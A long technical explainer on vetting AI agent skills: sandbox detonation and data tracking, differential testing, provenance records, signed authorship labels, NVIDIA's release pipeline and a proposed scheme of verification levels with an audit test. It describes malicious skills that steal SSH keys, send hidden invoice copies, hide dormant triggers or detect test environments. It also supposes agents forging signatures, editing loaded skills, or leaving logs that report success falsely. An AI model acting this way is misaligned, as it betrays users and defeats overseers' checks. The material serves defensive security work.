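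The study probably missed many malicious skills as well. It never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The reviewers read a tenth of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 93.2% of those contained triggers that hadn't fired within the 60 seconds. A dormant trigger isn't necessarily malicious, since a skill that sends a monthly reminder has one too, but a run that never reaches the code behind a trigger doesn't show that the code is safe.

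### Following marked data

A log can show that a skill read a private file and later contacted a server without showing whether the file's contents went to that server. SkillDetonate, which Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cloak and Detonate*, follows the data between the two events. It works like this:

1. SkillDetonate starts an ordinary agent in a container with the skill installed and records system calls.
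2. A layer of software between the container and the disk controls what each file access returns. The skill's own files open normally. A sensitive file, such as an SSH key, returns a marker like #data1 in place of its contents.
3. If the run produces a new instruction file in the skill's folder, SkillDetonate feeds it into the same session. The agent then acts on it as if it had come with the skill.
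4. SkillDetonate follows the marked data. When a program reads a marked file, every file that the program writes afterward counts as marked too, even if the program has compressed or encrypted the data. The agent sees only the marker, so a later command that contains #data1 must be using data from the sensitive file.
5. SkillDetonate reports the skill as malicious if marked data reaches a server that isn't on a trusted list. It also does so if the skill writes outside the permitted folders, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

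Suppose someone alters invoice-mailer so that the agent reads the user's SSH key and pastes it into a message. SkillDetonate would give the agent a marker and could follow it into send.py. But if the tester had put api.mail.example on the trusted list so that normal messages wouldn't raise an alarm, the stolen key would pass too. An extra copy of an invoice sent to a second address would also pass, although a person reading the recorded messages might notice the address.

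Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on a synthetic set of 450 malicious and 150 harmless skills, including disguised versions. SkillDetonate caught 97% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged three (2%) of the harmless ones. Without data tracking, the false-positive rate rose to 16%, because a harmless skill that read a sensitive file and separately contacted a server looked like it was stealing data. Without the third step, detection of skills whose instructions appeared only during the run fell from 95% to 30%.

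SkillDetonate detected 87% of 622 real malicious skills. The researchers took these from the 703 real examples in *MalSkillBench* by Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), leaving out 81 whose harm they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. A registry would have to judge those 81 too, and if SkillDetonate had missed them all, its detection rate would have been about 77%. The false-positive rate was measured only on the synthetic set, so it may not hold for real harmless skills.

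Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the real skills in their original form, and SkillDetonate caught 87.6%. The scanner caught about 10% of the same skills once they were disguised, while SkillDetonate still caught at least 84%. A test run is therefore most useful against an attacker who has prepared for scanners.

On real skills, SkillDetonate most often failed because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. In other cases the attacker's server no longer existed or the skill needed an account that the testers hadn't provided. A few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit.

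### Running the task with and without the skill

SkillSentry, from Li, Ying and colleagues, tries to create the conditions in which a skill would misbehave. It works out from the description what the skill needs to do, then searches the files for anything that might go beyond that and writes a test for each one. Each test specifies what might trigger the behavior and what evidence would show that it happened.

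Suppose SkillSentry finds code in send.py that looks for a key to the user's accounting system. It builds an ordinary environment that contains the invoices and the mail key, and a second one that also contains a fake accounting key as a decoy. A language model simulates the services that the skill contacts. The agent gets the same task in both environments, once with the skill and once without it. If the suspicion is correct, the four runs might go like this:

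| Environment | Without invoice-mailer | With invoice-mailer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The agent sends three invoices | The agent sends three invoices |
| With a fake accounting key | The agent sends three invoices | The agent sends three invoices, and send.py uploads the key |

Comparing the two runs in each row shows what changes when the skill is present, and comparing the rows shows whether the decoy triggered the change. Here the upload happens only when both the skill and the decoy are present, so the skill is the likely cause.

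SkillSentry reports an action as a violation only if it was completed, the skill's files explain it, and the advertised task doesn't require it. If the agent never reaches the suspected code, the result is "unresolved" rather than "safe". This distinction matters because a failed run and a clean run can both leave an empty list of violations.

A skill called oura-briefing is described as asking the user before it deletes temporary files. SkillSentry put decoy files in the relevant folder and gave no confirmation. In both the first test and a repeat, the files disappeared only when the skill was enabled. This is good evidence that the skill deletes files without asking, contrary to its description. It doesn't show that the author meant harm, because an honest programmer could have forgotten to write the check.

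The table compares SkillSentry with Skill Vetter, a language-model reviewer that only reads a skill's files. The Skill Vetter figures are from its version for OpenClaw.

| Test set | SkillSentry: malicious found | SkillSentry: harmless flagged | Skill Vetter: malicious found | Skill Vetter: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulSkillBench | 99.5% | None in the set | 89.0% | None in the set |
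| SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 4.2% | 97.5% | 49.5% |
| MalSkillBench | 94.7% | 2.3% | 98.7% | 3.9% |

SkillSentry's main advantage is on SkillTrustBench, where Skill Vetter flagged about half of the harmless skills. On MalSkillBench, reading the files worked about as well as running them. That benchmark should favor test runs, because Guo and colleagues accepted a generated malicious skill only if its harm had occurred in a monitored sandbox, which excluded any skill whose trigger never fired there.

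Li, Ying and colleagues also removed parts of SkillSentry to see what each contributed. When it ran skills without first reading them for suspicious behavior, it found only 8% of the malicious skills on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. When it skipped the runs without the skill, its average false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 10%. Many of the results for the reduced versions are multiples of 4%, which suggests small samples, but the drop in detection without prior reading is too large for sample size to matter much.

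*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) also prepares tasks and files to suit each skill. If a run fails because something is missing, it repairs the setup and tries again, and it can substitute a mock version of a service such as Gmail. It detected 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless ones. Unlike SkillSentry, it counts a skill as malicious even if the agent refuses to carry out the harmful step. That seems the better rule for a registry, because some users will run the skill with a less cautious model.

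### Code that no trial reaches

Suppose send.py sends a copy of an invoice to a second address only if the total is above $10,000. A tester who tries three invoices for $100 each will see three correct messages and nothing else. The record of these runs is accurate, but it doesn't cover the code that would harm a customer with larger invoices.

More runs help only if the inputs vary in the right way. If the harmful code runs on a fraction q of realistic tasks, the chance that n independent trials all miss it is:

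chance of missing it = (1 − q)^n

If one task in 50 involves a large enough invoice, a tester who runs five trials has about a 90% chance of missing the code and would need 149 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating the three $100 invoices 149 times would not help, because none of them is large enough to trigger the code.

Reading the code first is much more efficient. A reviewer or a system like SkillSentry can find the $10,000 condition and create an invoice that meets it. This fails if the condition isn't in the folder. For example, send.py might fetch the list of addresses that should receive copies from a server, and the server might return an empty list until December. The tester could see the request but not the later response. Ji and colleagues also warn that a skill may detect the test environment and behave well there, and conclude that no test run can guarantee complete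 coverage.

Half of the listings in the sample that Pandey and colleagues scanned could reach a shell, but only about one in twelve used one in a recorded run. The researchers also found a group of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. The test runs never started this script because no other file in those skills mentions it.

In the same study, reading the files flagged 303 listings as possible threats, and test runs flagged 44. Only 11 listings were flagged by both methods. Limited coverage partly explains the small overlap, but some test-run alarms were of types the researchers already knew to be unreliable.

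Combining the two kinds of evidence can help. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, gave the same language-model system different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
| Contents and a test run | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
| Contents, a test run and rule-based scans | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

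Their test agent was told to skip dangerous steps and record them. Some of the evidence is therefore the agent's account of a skill's instructions, not a record of actual harm.

### Chance, control runs and cost

An agent can take different steps each time it gets the same task, and a model judging the record can reach different conclusions. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 listings by both reading and running them, 84% received the same verdict as before. Most of the changed verdicts were for listings already near the threshold, but two listings went from benign to flagged. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once, for at most five minutes, so their results don't show how stable the verdicts are.

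Test results also depend on the choice of models. SkillSentry's average score was 93.6% when the same model wrote the tests and judged the results, and 73.9% when different models did the two jobs. Anyone publishing a result should therefore name the models, as with scans.

A control run, in which the agent does the same task without the skill, is necessary because agents do many things on their own initiative. An agent looking for invoices might search the home directory whether or not invoice-mailer is installed. The one-in-twelve figure for shell use may include commands that agents would have run anyway.

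One control run isn't always enough. Suppose an agent opens the address book in a quarter of its runs, with or without the skill. If a tester runs it once with the skill and once without, there is about a 19% chance (0.25 × 0.75) that it opens the address book only in the run with the skill, and the tester could wrongly blame the skill. The chance of getting that result in three independent pairs in a row is below 1%, so repeating a suspicious result before reporting it is worth the extra time.

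Because of all these runs, testing takes much more time and computation than scanning. SkillDetonate took about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, while Cisco's scanner took 21 seconds. On a sample of 200 skills from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry averaged 119 seconds and about 188,000 input tokens per skill, roughly 12 times as many tokens as SkillSpector with a model.

This is practical for a company that approves a few skills a month. SkillDetonate would need about 120 days on one machine, or 12 days on ten, to test the 67,453 skill versions that were on the ClawHub registry in May 2026. Each new version would need another test. A registry could save time by running only the skills that a scanner flags, as Liu and colleagues did, but it would never test the malicious skills that the scanner missed. Adding a random sample of unflagged skills would take little extra time and give the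 registry some idea of how many malicious skills the scanner was missing.

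## Records of who or what wrote a skill

A test run of invoice-mailer shows what the skill did, but not how it was written. "Provenance" can mean at least three different records of a skill's history, and a publisher may keep one carefully without keeping the others.

| Record | Example for invoice-mailer 1.0 | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bytes came from | A build service packed the folder from commit 9c41e7... | The build service |
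| Who or what composed the text | A developer wrote send.py, and an agent drafted SKILL.md | The people involved, or the agent's runtime |
| How the text changed afterward | A bookkeeper corrected step 2, then an agent shortened the file | The system that recorded each edit |

The author field in the header, `example-books`, names the firm that takes credit for the skill, so it isn't a reliable record of any of these.

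### What a build attestation covers

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an OpenSSF framework for protecting software between its source code and its users. Its best-known record is the build attestation, a signed statement of what a build service produced and what it started from. The statement uses the in-toto format, as OMS signatures do. A simplified one for invoice-mailer might contain:

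```
subject:      invoice-mailer-1.0.zip, sha256 83fe20...
source:       example-books/skills, commit 9c41e7...
build steps:  package-skill.yml
builder:      the code host's build service
finished:     2026-10-01 09:00 UTC
```

At SLSA's higher levels the build service signs this statement itself, so the publisher can't easily claim a false source. The user checks the signature and the hash, and confirms that the repository is the one she expected. If someone packed the ZIP file on a laptop and added a line to send.py, the build service would have no attestation matching that ZIP file.

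This is very useful when the build creates something new, such as a compiled program, because few people can read machine code and tell which source it came from. It adds less for most skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how much skills help agents, includes a survey of 767,430 public skills, of which 59.9% consisted of a single file. Building such a skill just means copying it, so a user can compare the copy with the commit directly.

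The attestation also starts at the commit, so it would be the same whether a developer typed SKILL.md, pasted it from a chat window, or accepted an agent's draft. Git takes the author's name and email address for each commit from the machine's settings, where anyone can enter any name, so an agent working on a developer's laptop may well commit under her name. The main exception is a build that runs a model to write part of the skill. The attestation then identifies the build steps that ran the model, which is evidence of machine authorship.

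### Why people ask who wrote a skill

One reason to record who or what wrote a skill is accountability. Suppose send.py waits two seconds between messages, and a maintainer who wants to remove the delay needs to know whether the mail service requires it. The developer who wrote the line might remember, but if an agent wrote it, its session has probably ended, and the model may only guess if asked again. The record matters less for deciding whom to blame, because a customer who receives somebody else's invoice will complain to example-books regardless of who or what wrote the script.

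People also worry that agents write worse skills than experts do, and that agents' mistakes compound. An agent might write a wrong tax rule into one skill, and later agents might follow it and copy it into others. If maintainers knew which skills agents had written, they could check those first or keep agents from learning from them. Researchers have partly tested both worries.

### Curated and self-generated skills in SkillsBench

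Li, Liu and colleagues gave agents 87 professional tasks, such as analyzing flood risk or repairing software, and checked the results with automatic tests. They ran every task with and without skills that contributors had chosen for it. Across 18 combinations of model and runtime, these curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

For three of the combinations, the researchers also tested skills that agents had written for themselves. In the first session, an agent told not to solve the task inspected it and wrote skills for it, following Anthropic's skill for creating skills. A new agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

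| Runtime and model | No skills | Self-generated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower with self-generated skills than with no skills. A few trials are missing, but even if all of them had passed, the agents would still have done better without the skills.

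Earlier results were much milder. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a loss of 1.3 points from self-generated skills and a gain of 16.2 from curated ones. The benchmark has changed since then, so the difference doesn't show that agents have become worse at writing skills. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), published results use sets of 85, 86 or 87 tasks, and some tasks common to these sets have new instructions, skills or environments.

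SkillsBench compares curated skills with self-generated ones, which doesn't show whether people write better skills than agents. The curated skills came from the top quarter of public skills by the researchers' quality score. They averaged 10.1 points out of 12, against 6.2 for public skills in general. The self-generated skills were drafts that nobody had selected or tested. Some curated skills may also contain text that an agent wrote, because contributors took them from public repositories or their own experience, and the benchmark requires only the task instructions to be written by people.

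The setup also caused part of the loss. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the second agent never looked at the generated skills, so they can't have affected the result. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one trial, and on a 3D file conversion task the first agent used up the trial before the second had produced anything.

Other failures did come from the skills' content. For a task that required the mass of a scanned object, the agent-written skill included a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimeters, and its script converted them, which made the answers wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill contained the opposite warning. But even this example is not clear-cut, because the benchmark's maintainers changed the test ten days later to also accept the millimeter reading.

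The best result for a self-generated skill is no more reassuring. On a task about a web page whose layout kept shifting, an agent passed every time with the self-generated skill and never with the curated one. The agent that wrote the skill had seen the page and listed which components to fix and in what order. Those instructions helped the second agent with this page but would be useless for any other.

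### What disappears when a model rewrites a skill

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents maintain expert-written skills. Six models each rewrote every skill 30 times in a row, with an instruction to find problems and improve it. The models had no tasks to try the skills on and no test results. Agents running on the same models then used the rewritten skills.

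On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after 30, so almost half of the drop came from the first rewrite. On a set of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, which is below the 81.1% achieved without any skill.

The researchers asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version, to find out what had gone missing. They split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and had a language model count how many of the ten drafts contained each item. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten drafts had survived, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models tended to drop what they would not have written themselves. When the researchers put the expert's items back, the agents recovered most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench,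 which is good evidence that the missing items caused much of the decline.

Suppose a bookkeeper at example-books adds a line to SKILL.md: "Send Brandt & Co. their invoices on weekdays only, because their server rejects weekend mail." No model would come up with that line by itself. An agent asked to tidy the file might drop it as clutter. The file would still read well, so nobody would notice the loss until an invoice was sent on a weekend and rejected.

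The experiment only partly supports the worry about self-reinforcing errors. It showed that true statements disappeared, but didn't test whether false ones spread from skill to skill. It also used thirty unsupervised rewrites, which is more than most skills will go through, though a single one is common. The experiment tested rewriting without feedback, so a person who revised an expert's instructions without trying them out might do some of the same damage.

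### The case for caring about review instead

Some evidence suggests that it matters less who wrote a skill than whether anything checked it. *Skill∞* (2026) describes an automatic method that starts from a generic skill and optimizes it for a task. On SkillsBench, its skills beat the human-curated ones:

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-generated, not optimized | 42.9% |
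| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Optimized by *Skill∞* | 60.7% |

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher pass rate of 71.1%, 40.5 points above the rate without skills. In this system, one session of a model writes a skill and tries it on the task. A second session, which can't see the skill or the first session's reasoning, writes tests for the output and explains any failures. The first session revises the skill until its output passes those tests. The system then runs the benchmark's real tests and tells the two sessions only whether the skill passed. If it failed, the second session writes harder tests and the cycle repeats.

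The system can repeat that last step up to five times per task, and it keeps the version with the best score. Its skills were therefore chosen using the same tests that later graded them. Few publishers have comparable tests. Example-books could test whether each sample invoice reached the right address, but somebody would have to write those tests first. However, the skills also raised the scores of six other models by roughly 35 to 44 points, so they weren't merely adapted to the quirks of the model that wrote them.

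The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) similarly finds that, across many systems, skill libraries that check new skills before admitting them usually do better than those that admit whatever an agent proposes. It notes that the evidence supports some checking over none but doesn't show that more checking is always better.

"Agent-written" also covers skills that were checked to very different degrees. Badhe and colleagues compared 19 systems for creating skills and recorded the kind of author and the kind of check in separate columns. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, tests a skill before keeping it, while Skill0 has no such check. An authorship label would put them in the same group because machines produce the skills in both.

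For a user deciding whether to install invoice-mailer, this view seems mostly right. A tested skill written by an agent is a better choice than an untested one written by a person. But a reviewer who sees only the final SKILL.md can't tell that the line about Brandt & Co. is missing. She needs the earlier version and a list of the changes. Knowing that an agent wrote a draft can also help her decide what to check, such as confident statements about units.

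### Testing a signed "human-written" label

Suppose a registry offers a human-written badge to any publisher who signs the statement "A person wrote every word of invoice-mailer 1.0," and Example-books signs it. The valid signature ties the claim to the firm's key but doesn't show that the claim is true.

A developer could copy a model's output into her editor, save it and sign it, and the bytes would be the same as if she had written it herself. A firm could also misreport who wrote a skill without knowing it, if a contractor sold it an agent's work as his own. An agent with shell access might even run the signing command itself, since signing keys are often stored on the laptop where the agent runs.

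Stricter procedures help a little. A hardware key that needs a physical touch makes it hard for an agent to sign a skill alone, but the developer can still paste in a model's text and then touch the key. If the registry required a recording of every keystroke, she could retype the text from a second screen.

The label is therefore a claim, and its value depends on who makes it. As with other signed claims, a company risks its reputation by labeling a skill falsely, but little deters the owner of a new account from doing so, especially if the badge brings in more installs.

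### What a runtime can record

Machine authorship is easier to document, because an agent writes files through tool calls that its runtime handles. When the agent creates SKILL.md, the runtime can compute the file's hash and sign a record containing that hash, the model's name, the session and the time. The signing key has to be somewhere the agent can't use it, or the agent could sign false records.

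Such a record shows that an agent wrote the file, but the agent may not have composed the text. A bookkeeper could dictate all the instructions and ask the agent to save them. Unless the record includes the conversation, a reader couldn't tell whether the bookkeeper or the model came up with them. A user who controls the runtime on her own laptop might also be able to forge a record, though forging one from a hosted service would be much harder.

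The lack of such a record is far weaker evidence that a person wrote the skill. Someone may have pasted a model's output from a chat window, used a runtime that keeps no records, or deleted the record before publishing.

How much a user can infer from a missing record depends on how many agent-written skills have one. Suppose agents wrote half the skills in a registry and half of those have a record. Two-thirds of the skills without a record are then human-written. If 90% of the agent-written skills had a record, that share would rise to about 91%. Both figures hold only if records go missing at random, which they wouldn't, because anyone who wanted to pass off an agent's work as their own would remove the record, which is as easy as deleting skill.oms.sig.

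A registry could reasonably mark some skills "agent-written" and the rest "unknown". If it labeled the rest "human-written", it would wrongly vouch for agent-written skills whose publishers had deleted the record. Even with the "unknown" label, if users treat "agent-written" as a warning, honest publishers will lose installs to those who delete their records.

### Skills with several authors

Many skills probably don't fit either label, "human-written" or "agent-written". Suppose an agent drafts a 40-line SKILL.md and a bookkeeper changes "the customer's latest address" to "the customer's billing address". That one word may keep invoices from going to the wrong address, but a label of "agent-written" or "98% AI" would hide the importance of her edit.

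A log of edits handles this case much better. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) presents Reactant, a tool for writing documents with an agent's help. The writer types a request at the place in the document where she wants a change. The agent edits the text, and Reactant saves the request together with the exact text before and after. It can then trace individual words through later edits. According to the paper, the record preserves what the writer asked for and what changed, but it doesn't show that the agent understood the request or that the new text is correct.

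An agent may also rewrite a person's text. The label "Written by a bookkeeper" would then be misleading about the current version of the skill, especially if the agent removed her line about weekend mail. SkillDiff, a method from Guo, Chen and colleagues, avoids the rewrite. It leaves the expert's text unchanged, marks the items that the model wouldn't have written by itself, and adds an instruction to follow them as written. This raised the average pass rate on SkillsBench by 4.8 points over the original skills.

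Sometimes a model writes an entire skill from a person's ideas. A tool described in *mimeo* (2026) turns an expert's public writings into a skill. Its prompt tells the model to give a source for every claim, but the program doesn't enforce this. In the project's published examples, four source labels pointed to nothing, and a separate test found a quotation credited to the wrong source. If such a skill carried the expert's name, users might think the expert had written or at least read it.

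Chainguard, a company that sells hardened open-source software, has made agent revision into a product. In March 2026, Chainguard (2026) announced a catalog of community skills, then in beta, that works like this:

1. The system takes a skill from a public registry.
2. Fixed rules and agents check it for security and quality problems.
3. An agent makes one fix at a time.
4. Chainguard publishes the skill once it passes all current rules, with a history of the changes as pull requests (proposed edits that others can inspect).
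5. If the original author releases a new version, the system repeats the process.

Suppose the catalog takes in the version of invoice-mailer that pre-approves the whole shell, and an agent replaces that pre-approval with one that covers only send.py. A user could then see this change separately from the rest of the text, which is a much better record than most skills have. But the record begins when the skill enters the catalog, so Chainguard's history wouldn't show whether an agent at example-books drafted the original.

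The catalog version's history helps a user decide whom to contact, which is more useful than naming one author. She should write to example-books about the wrong attachment, and to Chainguard if a script no longer has permission to run. As with SkillScope's rewritten skills, the publisher's signature no longer applies, so she also has to trust Chainguard.

Public information about the process comes from Chainguard's launch statement, which describes automatic checks and doesn't mention a person approving each change. The losses that Guo, Chen and colleagues measured are a reason to compare catalog versions with the originals on real tasks. Small fixes for specific rules may well do less harm than an open-ended instruction to improve the text, but their experiment didn't cover such fixes.

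### Authorship records in use

The skill format doesn't require any record of authorship, though publishers can put one in the free-form metadata.

*Scientific Agent Skills* reports who is listed as the author of each skill in a library of 163. K-Dense, the company that maintains the library, is listed for 131 skills, and outside contributors are listed for 24. Another four skills come from Anthropic's public repository, and the remaining four have no listed author.

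The company also explains how it usually writes its own skills. A language model produces a draft, then people review the text and, where they have the necessary software, test that the workflow basically works. The sample header in the paper contains this:

```
metadata:
  version: "1.0"
  skill-author: K-Dense Inc.
  last-reviewed: "2026-07-27"
```

Readers can learn from the paper, but not from the header alone, that a model probably wrote the first draft. The header field is still accurate, because it names the company that takes responsibility and gives the date of a review. But a researcher who counted the 131 skills as human-written would be badly wrong.

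Programs that generate skills can easily add a more specific record. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) describes a program that turns an expert's knowledge into a skill and writes a meta.json file into the skill's folder. The file records how the program generated the skill, which tools it used and how many corrections it has made since. A later user can edit or delete the file, so it is good evidence only if a signature covers the whole folder.

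Developers who keep their skills in Git can note an agent's help in a commit trailer, a line such as `Co-authored-by:` at the end of the commit message. Adding the line takes almost no effort, but it applies to the whole commit and doesn't show which parts the agent wrote. Anyone can leave it out. A copy of the skill's folder alone won't include it either, because the line is stored in the Git history.

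*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) suggests recording which skills were available in each agent run, which of them the agent used, and their sources and versions. This could help trace a mistake that has spread. Suppose an agent wrote three new skills while a skill with a wrong tax rule was loaded. The maintainer would know from the record to check those three, which they couldn't learn from an "agent-written" label alone.

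When a skill has no record of who or what wrote it, a registry might try software that estimates whether a model wrote the text. SkillsBench requires contributors to write its task instructions themselves, and screens the instructions with the detector GPTZero and human review. The maintainers reject submissions with deliberate grammar mistakes meant to fool the detector, and they automatically close submissions from contributors it has flagged several times. Li, Liu and colleagues describe the resulting set as 100% human-authored, which strictly means that every instruction passed the screening and a person labeled it as human-written.

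A detector would probably be less accurate on skills. The typical SKILL.md is only about 1,200 tokens, and much of it may be commands and numbered steps, which people and models write similarly. A registry would need to know the detector's measured error rates on skill files before acting on a verdict, because a false alarm would amount to accusing an honest author of lying. The maintainer wouldn't learn why send.py waits two seconds between messages, even from a correct verdict.

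## Review attestations and human approval

Whoever or whatever wrote invoice-mailer, a user may still want to know whether anyone has checked it. A reviewer can answer with a review attestation, a signed statement of which files she examined and what she found. For version 1.0, with invented values, it might contain:

```
subject:   invoice-mailer 1.0, folder hash 51d0ab...
reviewer:  Ames & Rowe, accountants
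method:    read all three files, sent 20 test invoices
finding:   reads one folder, runs send.py, uses the mail
           key, contacts only api.mail.example
date:      2026-10-05
```

The user checks the review attestation like any other signed claim and decides how much she trusts Ames & Rowe. The attestation covers only version 1.0, and the reviewer has to keep it outside the folder so that a strict check of the publisher's signature still passes.

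### Verification and signing

Verification here means evidence that a skill's behavior matches its manifest. For send.py, that means evidence that it contacts only the mail server and uses only the mail key. A signature shows only that example-books released the file.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that most agent runtimes ignore this difference and trust a skill once its signature checks out. It recommends treating every skill as "untrusted code until it is verified". Terminology adds to the confusion, because signing tools call their own check verification, and NVIDIA calls a skill verified once it has gone through the company's release process.

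### NVIDIA's release process

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes how the company prepares a skill for release. The author writes the skill and a set of test tasks, and then the process goes like this:

1. **Scan.** A program called SkillEvaluator checks the format and license, looks for personal data, and runs the SkillSpector scanner. The author fixes high-risk findings or records a reason for accepting them.
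2. **Duplicate check.** The program compares the skill with those in the catalog, so that NVIDIA doesn't publish the same capability under two names.
3. **Trial.** Agents attempt the test tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill. If the skill doesn't improve their results, it isn't ready for release.
4. **Skill card.** The author completes a document that names the skill's owner, license, intended use, output and known risks.
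5. **Signature.** NVIDIA signs the folder and publishes skill.oms.sig with it.
6. **Check by the consumer.** The user, or an automated system, checks the signature before installing the skill.

The option to accept a finding is necessary because scanners often raise false alarms. For invoice-mailer, the author could write that send.py passes the mail key to the service that issued it. A user who reads the report then has to judge whether that reason is good enough.

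NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* points out that a safe and correctly signed skill may still leave an agent no better off. The trial addresses this problem, which security checks miss, by measuring how well agents do the tasks. It doesn't measure whether the skill stays within its manifest. Evidence about a skill's limits comes mostly from the scan and from reviewers, who are supposed to confirm that the description matches the scripts and that the permissions aren't wider than necessary.

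NVIDIA has also changed the meaning of its label. In May 2026, it defined a verified skill as one that it had cataloged, scanned, signed and documented, with evaluation to follow. NVIDIA now includes evaluation in the definition and has published trial results for more than 300 skills on two runtimes. A copy from May may carry the label without having gone through a trial.

### What rests on NVIDIA's own word

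NVIDIA publishes these skills and also checks them, so the process doesn't provide an independent review. Outsiders can repeat some of the steps, though.

| Step | What an outsider can check | What rests on NVIDIA's word |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Run the same scanner on the files | The reasons for accepting a finding |
| Duplicate check | Search the public catalog | Very little |
| Trial | Repeat the published tasks | That the tasks resemble real use |
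| Skill card | Compare parts of it with the files | The known risks, and that a person reviewed the card |
| Signature | Check it against the certificate | That NVIDIA signs only skills that passed the earlier steps |

The trial's results depend heavily on which tasks the author chooses. If example-books tested invoice-mailer only on customers with different names, the skill would do well and the attachment error would never appear.

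The skill card depends most on the author's honesty. NVIDIA's *Skill Cards* covers what could go wrong with a skill and how the publisher reduces the risk. An honest card for invoice-mailer would warn of the attachment error, which neither a signature nor a permission list would reveal. But a malicious publisher would leave out the second address that receives copies.

NVIDIA's *skill-card-generator* has an agent draft the card from the skill's own files, then checks that somebody has removed the markers that call for human review. Someone can delete a marker without reading the text beside it, so its removal is weak evidence of review. In May, NVIDIA said its publishing flow "can include" human review, so the label alone doesn't show that a person has read the skill.

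The signature covers the entire folder, but the scan leaves out the evaluation files. If SKILL.md contained an instruction to consult a file among the test tasks, the agent could follow instructions that NVIDIA had signed but SkillSpector had not scanned. A user can remove this risk by deleting the evaluation files, but only after checking the signature.

### Four levels of verification

Metere proposes recording the result of a review in the skill's signed manifest, where the runtime can act on it. Each manifest lists the skill's capabilities and assigns the skill one of four levels. The level determines when the runtime asks a person to approve an irreversible action.

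| Level | Who assigns it, and on what evidence | Irreversible actions listed in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody, since this is the default | A person approves each one |
| Declared | An authorized signer who has examined the skill | No prompt |
| Tested | An authorized signer, after the skill also passes an audit test | No prompt, but the runtime repeats the audit test during the session and stops if it fails |
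| Formal | An authorized signer with a machine-checked proof | As for tested |

Metere calls the formal level "aspirational", since no tool yet produces such proofs for skills.

The operator (the person or company that runs the agent) decides who may assign each level and can delegate the work, for example to an automated testing system. When the runtime loads a skill, it rejects a manifest whose level is higher than its signer may grant. Example-books therefore can't mark its own skill as tested unless the customer has given it that authority. The agent can't raise a level during a session either. Metere chose fixed levels over a continuous numerical trust score partly because an agent might argue its way to a higher score.

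An action is reversible if the runtime can undo it alone, from a recent copy of whatever the action changed. A file edit is reversible if the runtime holds the change in memory and can still discard it. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file on a server the runtime doesn't control. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, so a skill could presumably read an SSH key without triggering an approval prompt.

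A user who sends 40 invoices with invoice-mailer gets at least 40 prompts if the skill is unverified. She gets none if Ames & Rowe is on her list of authorized signers and has declared the skill, because the manifest covers sending mail through api.mail.example. Nearly all of the reduction in prompts comes from this step, which depends on somebody having read the skill. The tested level adds monitoring but removes no more prompts.

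Suppose the web page of sending rules tells the agent to upload the invoices folder to a server the manifest doesn't list. In one passage of the paper, the runtime refuses such a call outright, while in another it may ask a person. Refusal is the safer rule, as with SkillGuard.

### Why a loaded skill may not change

After the runtime loads a skill, the skill's files and manifest must not change until the session ends. Otherwise an agent could load the reviewed invoice-mailer, rewrite send.py, and run the new script under the old script's level.

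The runtime treats any attempt to edit a loaded skill as an irreversible action. The attempt goes through the approval step, and the log records the decision and the hashes of the files before and after. If the operator approves the edit, the edited skill counts as a new skill and must be verified before the next session. This rule doesn't cover edits to the page of sending rules, but the manifest limits what a changed page can make the agent do.

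### The audit test

Metere's audit test compares two lists after a run. One list, D, contains the changes that somebody observes by comparing the state of the world before and after. The other, S, contains the actions that the runtime's log records as approved and successfully executed. The run passes if

D = S, counting only the operation and the target of each entry.

The lists have to match in number too, so two messages to the same customer count as two entries.

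For invoice-mailer, the operation is sending a message and the target is the recipient's address. The observed list should come from the mail service's record of sent messages, not from the output of send.py.

Suppose the runtime has approved one message each to customers A, B and C.

| What happens | Log of executed actions | Messages the mail service sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goes well | A, B, C | A, B, C | Pass |
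| send.py also sends a copy to X | A, B, C | A, B, C, X | Fail |
| The message to C fails, but the log records success | A, B, C | A, B | Fail |
| The message for C goes to D | A, B, C | A, B, D | Fail |
| C receives B's invoice | A, B, C | A, B, C | Pass |

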